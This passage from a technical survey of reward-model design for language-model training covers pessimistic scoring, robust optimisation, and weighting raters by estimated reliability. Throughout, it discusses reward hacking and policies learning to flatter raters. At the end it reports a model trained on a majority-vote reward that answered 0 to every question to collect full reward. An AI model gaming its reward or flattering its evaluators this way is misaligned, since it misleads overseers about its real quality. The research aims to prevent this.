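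average of b√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where M summarizes the features of the responses in the preference data. An adversary that must use one set of weights can deduct only

b√(ēᵀM⁻¹ē)

where ē is the average of e over the policy's responses. The second deduction is never larger, because uncertainties that point in opposite directions partly cancel.

AdvPO also subtracts the score of reference responses, such as good answers written by people, so the adversary can't reduce the objective by lowering all scores by the same amount. The penalty then depends on how far the policy's average features are from those of the references.

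The team compared policies trained on human preferences, using GPT-4 and human labelers to judge the responses. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO against a penalty on each response | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
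| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |
| Penalty on each response against ordinary PPO | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |

AdvPO and the separate penalty on each response used the same uncertainty estimate, but only AdvPO had reference responses, so the third row is not clear evidence that separate penalties are too harsh. On summaries, AdvPO beat its own version without references by a wider margin than it beat the separate penalty. If anything, this suggests that the separate penalty was better than AdvPO without references, although win rates don't always carry over in this way. Zhang and colleagues did not report a direct comparison of the two.

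In the last row, a separate penalty with a decent uncertainty estimate still beat ordinary PPO on both tasks, so the supposedly excessive pessimism was better than none in this experiment.

### Guarding against every reward that fits

Pessimism can also concern what a single score leaves out. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the score used in training has a correlation of r with true quality on the starting policy's behavior. Many possible definitions of true quality fit that description. Their max-min method trains the policy to do well under the worst of them. With scores scaled to have mean zero and variance one under the starting policy, it maximizes

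r × average score − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (average score)²)

where χ² is a measure of how far the policy's behavior has moved from the starting policy's. At r = 1 the score is fully trusted and the penalty vanishes. A smaller r means more pessimism.

The team compared this with ORPO, which also penalizes distance from the starting policy but optimizes a single fixed score. Four of the five tasks are simulations: controlling traffic, managing a pandemic, managing blood glucose and watering tomatoes. In the fifth, a language model trains against a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a second reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for true quality. In the table below, the starting policy scores zero.

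| Task | True quality: ORPO | True quality: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

On three of the five tasks, max-min had a better worst case than ORPO but 25% to 35% lower true quality. On the other two, it did better on both measures. The comparison of true quality gives ORPO an advantage, because the team chose ORPO's settings using the true score, which a developer normally doesn't have. The worst-case comparison gives max-min an advantage, because it trains on that quantity.

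The enormous negative numbers come from an adversary that can assign terrible scores to situations the starting policy almost never encountered. Guarding against all of these possibilities may be a waste. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that allows only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the distance between vehicles. On the traffic task, its true quality was 16.46, nearly as high as ORPO's 16.91, and its worst case among these more plausible rewards was 0.20, compared with −0.69 for ORPO. On the pandemic task, its true quality was 3.65, well above both alternatives. When the evaluation added features missing from training, the restricted version's worst-case lead over the general method vanished on the traffic task (−0.12 against −0.06) and shrank on the pandemic task (−0.17 against −1.11). Guarding against a narrower set of possible errors thus preserves more usefulness,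 provided that the set includes the real error.

Their sweep over r shows how much the right amount of pessimism varies. These are true scores on each simulation's original scale, where higher is better.

| r | Tomatoes | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5.96 | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1,428 | −18.5 | −169.3 |
| 0.4 | 8.24 | −733 | −19.2 | −113.5 |
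| 0.7 | 0.16 | −1,399 | −11.0 | −51.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.02 | −1,359 | −11.2 | −33.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −1,337 | −11.1 | −48.2 |

A middle level of pessimism works best for the tomato and traffic tasks, while the pandemic and glucose tasks need much less. For glucose, the team picked r = 0.9 because it had the best worst-case result, although r = 0.8 gave clearly better true results.

In the row for r = 0.1, all four policies ended up far worse than where they started, even though pessimism this extreme should keep a policy close to its starting point. The method has to estimate the distance χ² with a separate network, and errors in that estimate may be responsible. Setting pessimism very high is therefore not a reliable way to stay safe.

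### How search pressure changes the price

Best-of-n sampling makes search pressure easy to study, because n sets it directly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that its possible loss from a flawed reward model grows with √n, and propose a pessimistic alternative. The starting model writes many responses to a prompt, and each gets the weight

max(0, (score − threshold)/β)

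The threshold is set so that the weights average one, and the method picks a response with probability proportional to its weight. A small β puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring response, as in best-of-n, while a large β spreads the weight out until the choice is close to what the starting model would have written.

Compared with a chosen good policy, the loss in true quality is at most a constant times

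√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's responses. C measures how rarely the starting model writes what the good policy writes. If the good policy always gives one particular answer and the starting model gives it once in 100 attempts, C is 100. The second term is the cost of pessimism and the third is the cost of overoptimization. Their sum is smallest at β = ε/√C.

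The formula is consistent with the earlier point about unusual responses. At a fixed β, the usefulness lost to pessimism is proportional to C, so the loss is 25 times larger when the good answer is 25 times rarer. The formula also implies that a more accurate reward model needs less pessimism.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions with up to 8,192 responses per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the starting model, Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models.

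| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K: pessimistic / best-of-n | MMLU: pessimistic / best-of-n | MATH: pessimistic / best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +5.6 / +4.1 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +18.4 / +15.4 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.0 / +12.1 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +12.4 / +13.1 | +21.1 / +16.2 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

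With the weakest reward model, heavy search made the answers worse on two of the three tests, and pessimism prevented most of the damage. With the Llama reward model, pessimism wasn't needed, and it scored below best-of-n every time, but by less than one point. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, and the results use the best β for each case, which favors the pessimistic method.

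The best argument against treating the loss of usefulness from pessimistic scoring as fixed is that, under strong optimization, the realistic alternative to a cautious policy is often one that has learned to exploit its raters. Coste and colleagues found that pessimism raised final quality when labels were noisy, and Eisenstein and colleagues saw small gains with their weakest reward models.

Pessimistic scoring helps less when the search is weak. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the plain mean is essentially optimal under a heavy KL penalty. That follows partly from their default of using one weight for both the KL penalty and the adversary, but it also makes sense because a policy that can't move far has little chance to find badly overrated responses. A penalty for disagreement then mostly affects ordinary good ones.

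### A different kind of conservatism

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that conservative training can amplify later reward hacking. The experiment varied β, the DPO weight that keeps the policy close to its starting model while it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. It did not vary how the raters' scores were combined. In the later stage, where the hacking was measured, every policy trained on the plain mean of three reward models. The experiment therefore does not show whether pessimistic scoring has the same effect, which would be a serious hidden drawback.

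The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter model and three values of β. Hacking damage was the accumulated amount by which the reward models' score exceeded GSM8K accuracy, each measured relative to its starting value. It was 31.1 for β = 0.31, 43.0 for β = 1 and 145.8 for β = 2.38.

This is weak evidence even for the paper's own claim:

- Three results fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.
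- The later stage had its own penalty for moving away from the starting point, and that penalty also grew with β. The policies therefore differed in more than their earlier training.
- The gap between relative score and relative accuracy was negative most of the time, so the damage figure counts only the exceptions.
- The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes responses less varied. Measured variety was almost identical across the three policies, and the proof in the appendix shows it increasing with β, the opposite of the stated claim.

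The result says nothing about whether a minimum or an uncertainty penalty would cause the same problem.

### Measuring the cost

A developer can measure how much usefulness pessimistic scoring loses from the runs already needed to choose λ, provided that they all use the same prompts, training length and KL weight. For each run's final responses, the developer can record usefulness (average quality according to an outside check) and overstatement (the ensemble's plain mean score minus that quality). The plain mean is the right score for every run because a penalized score falls as λ rises even if the responses stay the same.

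Suppose the starting model writes responses A, B and C from the constructed example equally often, and Huang and colleagues' method uses the responses' mean scores of 5.2, 5.4 and 3.6.

| β | Usefulness | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (always the highest score) | 2.00 | 3.40 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.87 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.20 |
| Very large (starting model) | 3.67 | 1.07 |

Overstatement keeps falling as pessimism increases, but usefulness peaks near β = 1. A developer who looked only at overstatement would choose the largest β and get the starting model back. Even at its peak, usefulness is far below A's quality of 6, because B has the highest mean score and this method never gives a response more weight than one with a higher mean score.

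Plotting usefulness against overstatement, with one point per run, makes the common cases easy to recognize. If usefulness falls as soon as the penalty is added, the search was too weak to need a penalty. If it falls while overstatement hardly changes, the raters probably share the same error.

Averages can hide the specific ways pessimistic scoring fails, so it is worth also measuring the share of good responses whose scores a single rater pulled down, the refusal rate on answerable questions, and the spread of combined scores within each prompt. It also helps to include some prompts whose best answers are unusual. Evaluators should take all these measurements at several points in training, since the benefit for w = 0.4 in Yan and colleagues' experiment more than doubled between 200 and 800 steps.

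*RVPO* (2026) varied the strength of a penalty on the variance between training objectives and measured performance on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Performance rose and fell irregularly as the penalty grew, but some of that may be chance because each setting was run only once. *RVPO* then trained the chosen setting with five random seeds. Five is a sensible minimum for the two or three best candidates in any such sweep.

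## Estimating each rater's reliability and weighting by it

Weighting raters by reliability can keep a strict rater from vetoing good answers, if the developer knows or can estimate which raters are usually right.

### Votes from raters of known accuracy

In the simplest case, each rater says which of two responses is better and is right with a known probability p, independently of the others. If either response is equally likely to be the better one, each vote multiplies the odds in favor of the response it supports by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best decision is a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is

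ln(p/(1 − p))

Berend and Kontorovich (2013) credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. For any pattern of votes, the rule picks the answer under which that pattern is more probable, and no rule can do better.

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the weaker raters have a combined weight of 2.03, so the weighted vote follows the better rater even when all five disagree with them, and it is right 90% of the time. A plain majority of the six, with a coin toss for ties, is right only 77% of the time. It would take about 40 independent raters at 60% for a plain majority to be right 90% of the time. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, because reversing that rater's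 votes makes them 90% accurate.

Developers usually have to estimate p from questions with known answers. If a rater gets k of m right, the obvious estimate is k/m, but it gives infinite weight to anyone with a perfect record, even on five questions. Berend and Kontorovich show that no single rule is best for every set of accuracies, although there is a best rule once the developer specifies how likely each accuracy is before seeing any answers. If all accuracies are equally likely, the weight becomes ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)), which is 1.79 for five right out of five and 2.11 for 90 out of 100.

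They also analyze a cruder weight for raters with very short records, k/m − ½. It is always finite, but it can't take full advantage of one excellent rater. A rater with 90% accuracy gets 0.4, and five with 60% accuracy get 0.5 together, so the five now win when they all disagree with the better rater.

Adding log-odds weights assumes that raters' errors are independent, an assumption that is easily violated. If the five weaker raters always voted the same way, their combined weight should be 0.41 instead of 2.03. The errors of language-model judges are strongly correlated, so adding their weights can badly overstate how much evidence a large panel provides.

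### Weights for numeric scores

For numeric scores, the natural aim is to make the error of the weighted average as small as possible. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the raters' errors, with each rater's offset removed, and let the weights w sum to one. The combined error then has variance wᵀΣw. At the minimum, moving a sliver of weight from one rater to another can't change this variance, so every rater's error must have the same covariance with the combined error. That means Σw is a constant times **1**, a column of ones, which gives the solution that Afrin and Shihab state:

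w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

If the raters' errors are independent, each rater's weight is proportional to one over their error variance. Two raters with variances of 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined score has a variance of 0.8. The plain mean has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the better rater alone.

The formula also accounts for groups of raters who share errors. If three raters have equal error variances but two of them always make the same errors, the best weights are one half for the independent rater and one half for the pair, whereas a plain mean gives the pair two thirds.

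Strong correlations between raters' errors can make a weight negative. If the errors of the two raters with variances of 1 and 4 have a covariance of 1.5, the weights become 1.25 and −0.25. The noisier rater's error is partly an exaggerated copy of the better rater's, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the better rater's error and lowers the variance from 1 to 0.875. A negative weight is fine for scoring a fixed set of responses but risky in a training target, because the policy can then raise its combined score by writing responses that the noisier rater scores low. Afrin and Shihab note that requiring non-negative weights turns the calculation into a constrained optimization problem. In this example, the solution is to use the better rater alone.

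Estimating Σ still takes outside checks, and no choice of weights removes an error that all raters share.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It alternates between guessing the answers from the current error rates and updating the error rates from those guesses.

The table shows a small example, in which raters X, Y and Z have voted on the same ten pairs of responses.

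| Votes | Number of pairs | Majority right, after one round |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 4 | 99.2% |
| Z alone disagrees | 4 | 98.2% |
| Y alone disagrees | 1 | 60% |
| X alone disagrees | 1 | 60% |

The first step is to treat the majority vote as the truth. X and Y each match it on nine pairs and Z on six, so their first estimated accuracies are 90%, 90% and 60%. These accuracies then give a probability for each answer. Where Y alone disagrees, X's vote multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 9, Y's divides them by 9, and Z's multiplies them by 1.5. The resulting odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

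The next step uses these probabilities to recalculate the raters' accuracies. Z's expected number of correct votes is 4 × 0.992 on the pairs where all three agree, 4 × 0.018 where Z is alone, and 2 × 0.6 on the other two pairs, for a total of 5.24 out of 10. Z's estimated accuracy falls from 60% to 52%, and the estimates for X and Y fall slightly, to 89%. Further rounds lower Z's estimate to 50%, which gives Z a weight of zero. The first estimate for Z was too high because Z's own vote had decided the majority on the two pairs where X and Y disagreed.

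No round makes the observed votes less probable, so the procedure converges, though not always to the best solution. The full version replaces each rater's single accuracy with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true answer. This can distinguish a rater who errs equally in both directions from one who calls everything a tie.

The method assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes the same assumption when it applies the method to language-model judges. X and Y look accurate because they agree with each other, but a shared preference for flattery would produce the same agreement. The method also needs an assumption about direction, because reversing every inferred answer and replacing each accuracy p with 1 − p explains the votes equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*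 chooses the version that agrees with the majority.

### Using the estimates to train a language model

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds Dawid–Skene estimation into DPO. Its method, RGPO, estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator, with categories for preferring the first response, preferring the second, and a tie. It trains on the preference it infers for each comparison and drops comparisons it infers to be ties. It also mildly downweights comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. In the tested version, an evenly split comparison gets a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one gets 0.88.

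RGPO needs several labels per comparison and a way to tell which labels came from the same person. Of the two datasets used, MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, but HelpSteer2 does not, so the team treated each label position in the HelpSteer2 records as one annotator. Each of the resulting six "annotators" may combine labels from several people, though their estimated reliability still ranged from 0.48 to 0.70.

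On MultiPref, adding RGPO to DPO raised a Llama model's length-corrected win rate against a GPT-4 model from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. However, a Qwen model trained the same way fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard. The largest gain came on HelpSteer2 with another training method, SimPO. SimPO alone lowered the Llama model's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%, and adding RGPO brought it back up to 26.1%.

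Most of the benefit seems to come from the inferred labels. Using them without the consistency weights gave a length-corrected win rate of 37.5%, while using the weights with ordinary combined labels gave 35.8%. Part of that benefit may come from dropping doubtful comparisons, because RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting. Dropping the comparisons on which annotators reported the least confidence helped less, giving 36.1%.

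### Learning trust together with the reward

Dawid–Skene estimation works best when several raters judge the same items. A reward model can link raters who judged different items, because what it learns from one rater's comparisons changes its scores for the responses that others compared. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this in a method called TriTrust-PBRL, where PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning. They add one trust parameter per rater, α_k, to the Bradley–Terry model:

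P(rater k prefers item 1) = σ(α_k ΔR)

Here ΔR is the reward model's score for item 1 minus its score for item 2, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). When the scores differ by 1, a rater with α = 2 prefers the higher-scoring item 88% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −2 prefers the higher-scoring item 12% of the time.

Training adjusts the reward model and the trust parameters together to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The slope of the loss with respect to α_k is the sum, over rater k's comparisons, of

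[σ(α_k ΔR) − y] × ΔR

where y is 1 if the rater preferred item 1 and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves α_k in the opposite direction to this slope. Take a rater with α_k = 0 and a comparison with ΔR = 2. If the rater prefers item 1, the term is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, so α_k rises. If the rater prefers item 2, the term is +1 and α_k falls.

Trust therefore ends up positive for a rater who usually agrees with the reward model and negative for one who usually disagrees. For a rater who guesses, the updates cancel at α_k = 0 and, on average, return α_k there if it drifts. If every score difference had size 2, a rater who agreed 88% of the time would settle at α_k = 1, and one who agreed 12% of the time would settle at −1. In general, α_k times the score difference is the log-odds of the rater's choice, so this is the optimal vote weight again, adjusted for how easy the comparison is.

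The same parameter controls how the rater affects the reward model. The slope of the loss with respect to ΔR is α_k[σ(α_k ΔR) − y], so a rater with zero trust has no influence, and one with negative trust moves the scores against their stated preferences, which makes a consistently wrong rater useful. In a simulated walking task, Hosseini and colleagues compared mixtures of raters that differed only in whether one rater guessed or always leaned the wrong way. With 500 comparisons, the mixture with the wrong-leaning rater did better in three of four cases, and in one the policy's return was 533, compared with 263 for the mixture with the guessing rater.

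### Why the majority sets the direction

The model depends only on the product α_k ΔR, so reversing the sign of every score and every trust parameter leaves each predicted choice unchanged. A solution that rewards good behavior and gives the reliable raters positive trust therefore fits the comparisons exactly as well as one that rewards bad behavior and gives those raters negative trust. Collecting more comparisons can't resolve this ambiguity.

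The starting point of training determines whether the model learns the true reward or its mirror image. Hosseini and colleagues start the reward model with all scores equal and give every rater the same trust, so the first step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in which all raters have equal influence. With three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, who tends to prefer the worse item, this step moves the scores toward the true reward. As the scores separate, trust in the reliable raters grows and trust in the adversary becomes negative, which reinforces the movement toward the true reward. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, the same process favors the mirror image.

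If the reward model starts with large random scores, the raters who happen to agree with those scores initially get the most weight. The team ran each combination 200 times on synthetic data and counted a run as correct if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

| Raters | Correct, equal start | Correct, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
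| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

An arbitrary starting direction should be right about half the time, so it doesn't fully explain rates as low as 18%. The starting scores don't have to be exactly equal. At least 92% of runs were correct in every mixture where reliable raters outnumbered adversaries when the typical starting difference was 0.5 or less, which is about what an ordinary neural network gives in this setup.

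The team then tried all 66 possible panels of ten raters, each rater being reliable, guessing or adversarial. When training started with all raters treated equally, about 99% of runs were correct if reliable raters outnumbered adversaries. The rate fell to roughly chance when the two groups were equal in number, and training went in the wrong direction when adversaries outnumbered reliable raters. Guessing raters hardly mattered, except that having many of them made the results less clear-cut when the other two groups were close in number. Reliable raters therefore need to outnumber the adversaries, but they don't need to be a majority of the panel.

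The adversaries in these tests mostly err in one consistent way. In a panel of four with one adversary, the adversary's trust settled near zero when it reversed its preferences on only half of its comparisons, and was slightly positive when it reversed them on a quarter. A flattering rater is probably more like these part-time adversaries, since it may judge ordinary questions well and fail only where flattery is possible. A single trust value per rater averages over both situations, and Hosseini and colleagues list context-dependent trust as future work.

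### Effects on trained policies

Hosseini and colleagues also trained policies for simulated robots, using four simulated raters who each judged different pairs of behavior. In the main test, one rater was adversarial. When the task was to sweep an object into a target with a robot arm, policies trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for policies trained on the true reward. The success rate with equal weighting stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL reached a return of about 800, and none of the three alternatives exceeded 570.

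The margins were smaller when the fourth rater guessed instead of preferring the worse behavior. This makes sense because RIME and similar methods are meant for scattered errors, so the adversarial test falls outside their intended use. In every policy test, either reliable raters outnumbered adversaries or the test was meant to show what happens when they don't, so these tests provide little evidence about panels whose composition is unknown.

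A fairer comparison is with a Dawid–Skene version of the same reward model, which learns each rater's probability of reporting the better item. In principle, it can also reverse an adversary's answers. On the walking task, with two reliable raters, two who guessed and one adversary, its return levelled off at about 850 and later dropped to around 700, while TriTrust-PBRL stayed near 950. TriTrust-PBRL limits trust to between −1 and 1 and gives raters with low trust less weight in the reward loss. Without this weighting, its return stalled at about 550 because the two guessing raters still had too much influence.

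### When labels are scarce or anonymous

Many preference datasets have one label per comparison and no record of who gave it. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate one weight per comparison instead of one per rater. If the policy's implied scores give the labeled preference a probability of p, the model of the label is

P(label) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

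At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at w = ½ the comparison has no effect, and at w = 0 training reverses the label. When the policy gives a label probability p = 0.1, the reversed label has probability 0.9, so without a penalty for lowering w, the method would reverse every label that the policy contradicts. The penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the contradiction is strong.

A single label gives limited evidence of whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues show that even when the true score difference d is known, and flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a difference of one point and 5% for three points. The method also needs a first DPO fit that already points in the right direction, because all later weights depend on it.

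They tested it by randomly flipping labels in about 20,000 comparisons and training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows win rates against DPO policies trained on the unflipped labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

The method prevented the decline seen with DPO, but it down-weighted only 30–31% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. It also outperformed DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of the gain probably comes from putting less weight on comparisons that the policy finds hard to fit. An existing method, PLC-DPO, did equally well on average. Because the flips were random, the experiment doesn't test what happens when the labels systematically favor flattery. The first fit would learn that preference, and the weights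 would then preserve it.

Small samples are a problem even when the rater is known. In Huang, Zong and colleagues' data, the annotators with the lowest estimated reliability were mostly people who had labeled very little. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates toward the average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to calibration, the conversion between a shared reward model's score and each person's own rating scale:

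rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

PEBS fits a slope and an offset for each rater and combines each with the average over all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much raters truly differ and V is the variance of that rater's estimate. If τ² is 1, a rater with few ratings and V = 4 keeps only 20% of the individual estimate, while one with many ratings and V = 0.25 keeps 80%.

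On the PRISM dataset, with 1,394 raters and a scale from 0 to 100, PEBS lowered the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6%. Separate fits without shrinkage reached 23.7. PEBS did better than a common slope and offset with at least five ratings per person, but worse with about three. It predicted 72% of raters better and 28% worse. It can also fail completely, as when prediction errors more than doubled with reward models built on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B that Raj had trained to score coherence.

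PEBS is useful for putting raters' scores on a common scale before applying another rule, but it does not identify which raters to trust. As long as a rater's slope is positive, the calibrated scores rank responses in the same order as the original scores, and the share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.3% with and without PEBS. Its shrinkage formula could also be used to stabilize estimates of reliability.

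*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets weights without preference labels. Its raters are ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, which one reward model scores separately. It measures the spread of each rule's scores by their entropy H, which is zero when all scores are the same and largest when every score is equally common. Each rule's weight is proportional to e^(−H/2), so rules with more spread-out scores count less.

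The reason for this choice is that rules with higher entropy agreed less often with people's preferences in two preference datasets, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96. On the safety part of a reward-model benchmark, the entropy weights gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network trained to choose the weights. With a different base model, the entropy weights gave 83.1% and equal weights gave 77.7%.

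The correlation is strong for these ten rules, but assuming it holds for other raters is risky. The formula gives the highest possible weight to a rater that scores everything the same. An accurate rater that uses ten scores equally often has an entropy of 2.30. A flattering rater that gives a 10 to half the responses and a 4 to the rest has an entropy of 0.69, so it would get more than twice the weight. Li and colleagues prove that a rule gets almost no weight in training if its scores don't separate better responses from worse ones. But widely spread scores can separate them perfectly, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a rule is uninformative.

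The methods differ mainly in what they estimate and in the data they need.

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| RGPO | A confusion matrix for each rater | Several labels per comparison, and rater identities or a stand-in |
| TriTrust-PBRL | A positive or negative trust value for each rater | Rater identities, and more reliable raters than adversaries |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | A weight for each comparison | One label per comparison, and a first fit in the right direction |
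| PEBS | A slope and an offset for each rater | Rater identities, and at least five numeric ratings each |
| ENCORE | A weight for each scoring rule | Only the scores, if low entropy really goes with accuracy |

### Good weights in the constructed example

Suppose one of these methods, or a set of outside checks, has given the five raters in the constructed example sensible trust weights: 0.4 for each accurate rater, 0.05 for each flattering rater and 0.1 for the strict one. If the raters' errors were independent, these would be the minimum-variance weights when the error variance was eight times as large for each flattering rater, and four times as large for the strict one, as for each accurate rater. Because the two flattering raters make identical errors, the exact formula would give them only about 0.05 combined.

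| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Plain mean | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Weighted mean | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The useful answer A now wins easily. Its score is close to its true quality, and the strict rater's 1 lowers it only a little. The weights don't have to be precise. If the other three raters keep their relative weights, A stays ahead of the flattering B until the two flattering raters together hold about 46% of the total weight. They would pass that point if the estimation method mistook their agreement for accuracy.

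Even good weights leave the policy some incentive to flatter. B ties with C, although C is better, and a one-point increase from each of the two raters that reward flattery still adds 0.1 to the combined score, compared with 0.4 under the plain mean.

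## How learned trust shifts to flattering raters, and how outside checks correct it

Trust weights that start out good can get worse during training, because the policy influences the evidence used to set them. When the weights depend on agreement, this can create a feedback loop. Raters close to the consensus gain weight, and the policy learns to write responses they praise. On those responses, these raters' scores are even closer to the consensus, because they now largely determine it.

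Suppose this drift has left the panel in the constructed example with weights of 0.05 for each accurate rater, 0.4 for each flattering rater and 0.1 for the strict one. The flattering response B now scores 8.45 and the useful response A scores 5.55. B's lead has grown from 0.2 points under the plain mean to 2.9 under the drifted weights.

### How the weights drift

The simplest cause is that most of the raters are flattering. Trust based on agreement then favors the wrong raters before the policy has learned anything. Similarly, TriTrust-PBRL learns the reverse of the true reward when adversaries outnumber reliable raters.

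Good raters can form such a majority too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions may change what raters prefer, and that raters who share those conditions may change together. Suppose raters choose a soothing answer over a more useful one 40% of the time normally, but 70% of the time when exhausted. If they make half their judgments while exhausted, the soothing answer wins 55% of comparisons. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal this. The paper proposes a way to test its hypothesis but presents no data, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing responses.

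Weights can also shift toward flattering raters when they are a minority, if the policy's responses give them no occasion to flatter. If we weight each of the five raters in the example by one over its average squared distance from the consensus, using the plain mean as the initial consensus, the result depends on which responses we include in the estimate.

| Responses used | Rounds | Flattering raters' weight | Score of A | Score of B |
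|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 29% | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 15% | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| A and C only | 1 | 65% | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| A and C only | 2 | 86% | 6.0 | 8.9 |

On A and C, the flattering raters give moderate scores close to everyone else's, so they look like the best raters. A starting policy that rarely flatters mostly produces responses like A and C. Once the flattering raters hold 86% of the weight, flattery increases the reward, and the policy starts writing responses like B. Adding B to the estimate no longer helps by then, because the consensus on B is 8.9 and the flattering raters' 10s are the closest scores to it.

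Lenient raters also gain weight as the policy improves. Consider a rater that accepts every answer and a careful one that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. When half the policy's answers are right, the lenient rater is right 50% of the time and the careful one 85%, so their log-odds weights are 0 and 1.73. When 92.5% of the answers are right, the lenient rater is right 92.5% of the time and the careful one 89%, so the weights become 2.51 and 2.12, although neither rater has changed. The policy can then raise its score with wrong answers that only the lenient rater accepts.

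Estimating separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers prevents this. The careful rater's acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, while the lenient rater's acceptance leaves them unchanged.

A developer can also create the problem directly by letting the training step that raises the policy's score also adjust the trust weights. Adding weight to a rater changes the combined score in proportion to that rater's score, so the step shifts weight toward whichever rater gives the highest score, the opposite of the worst-case rule, which uses the lowest.

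### When agreement is the reward

The loop is easiest to see in training methods that use agreement as the reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method in which the policy writes several solutions to a problem and is rewarded for those that reach the most common answer, so its own samples act as the raters.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the policy toward its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. If a policy gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and another wrong answer 25%, a vote over enough samples nearly always picks the 40% answer, and training then makes that answer even more common.

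A model can earn this reward with an answer unrelated to the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used it to train a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions. By step 846, the model answered 0 to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel. Its working contained the correct answers, but every sample ended in 0, so they all got full reward.

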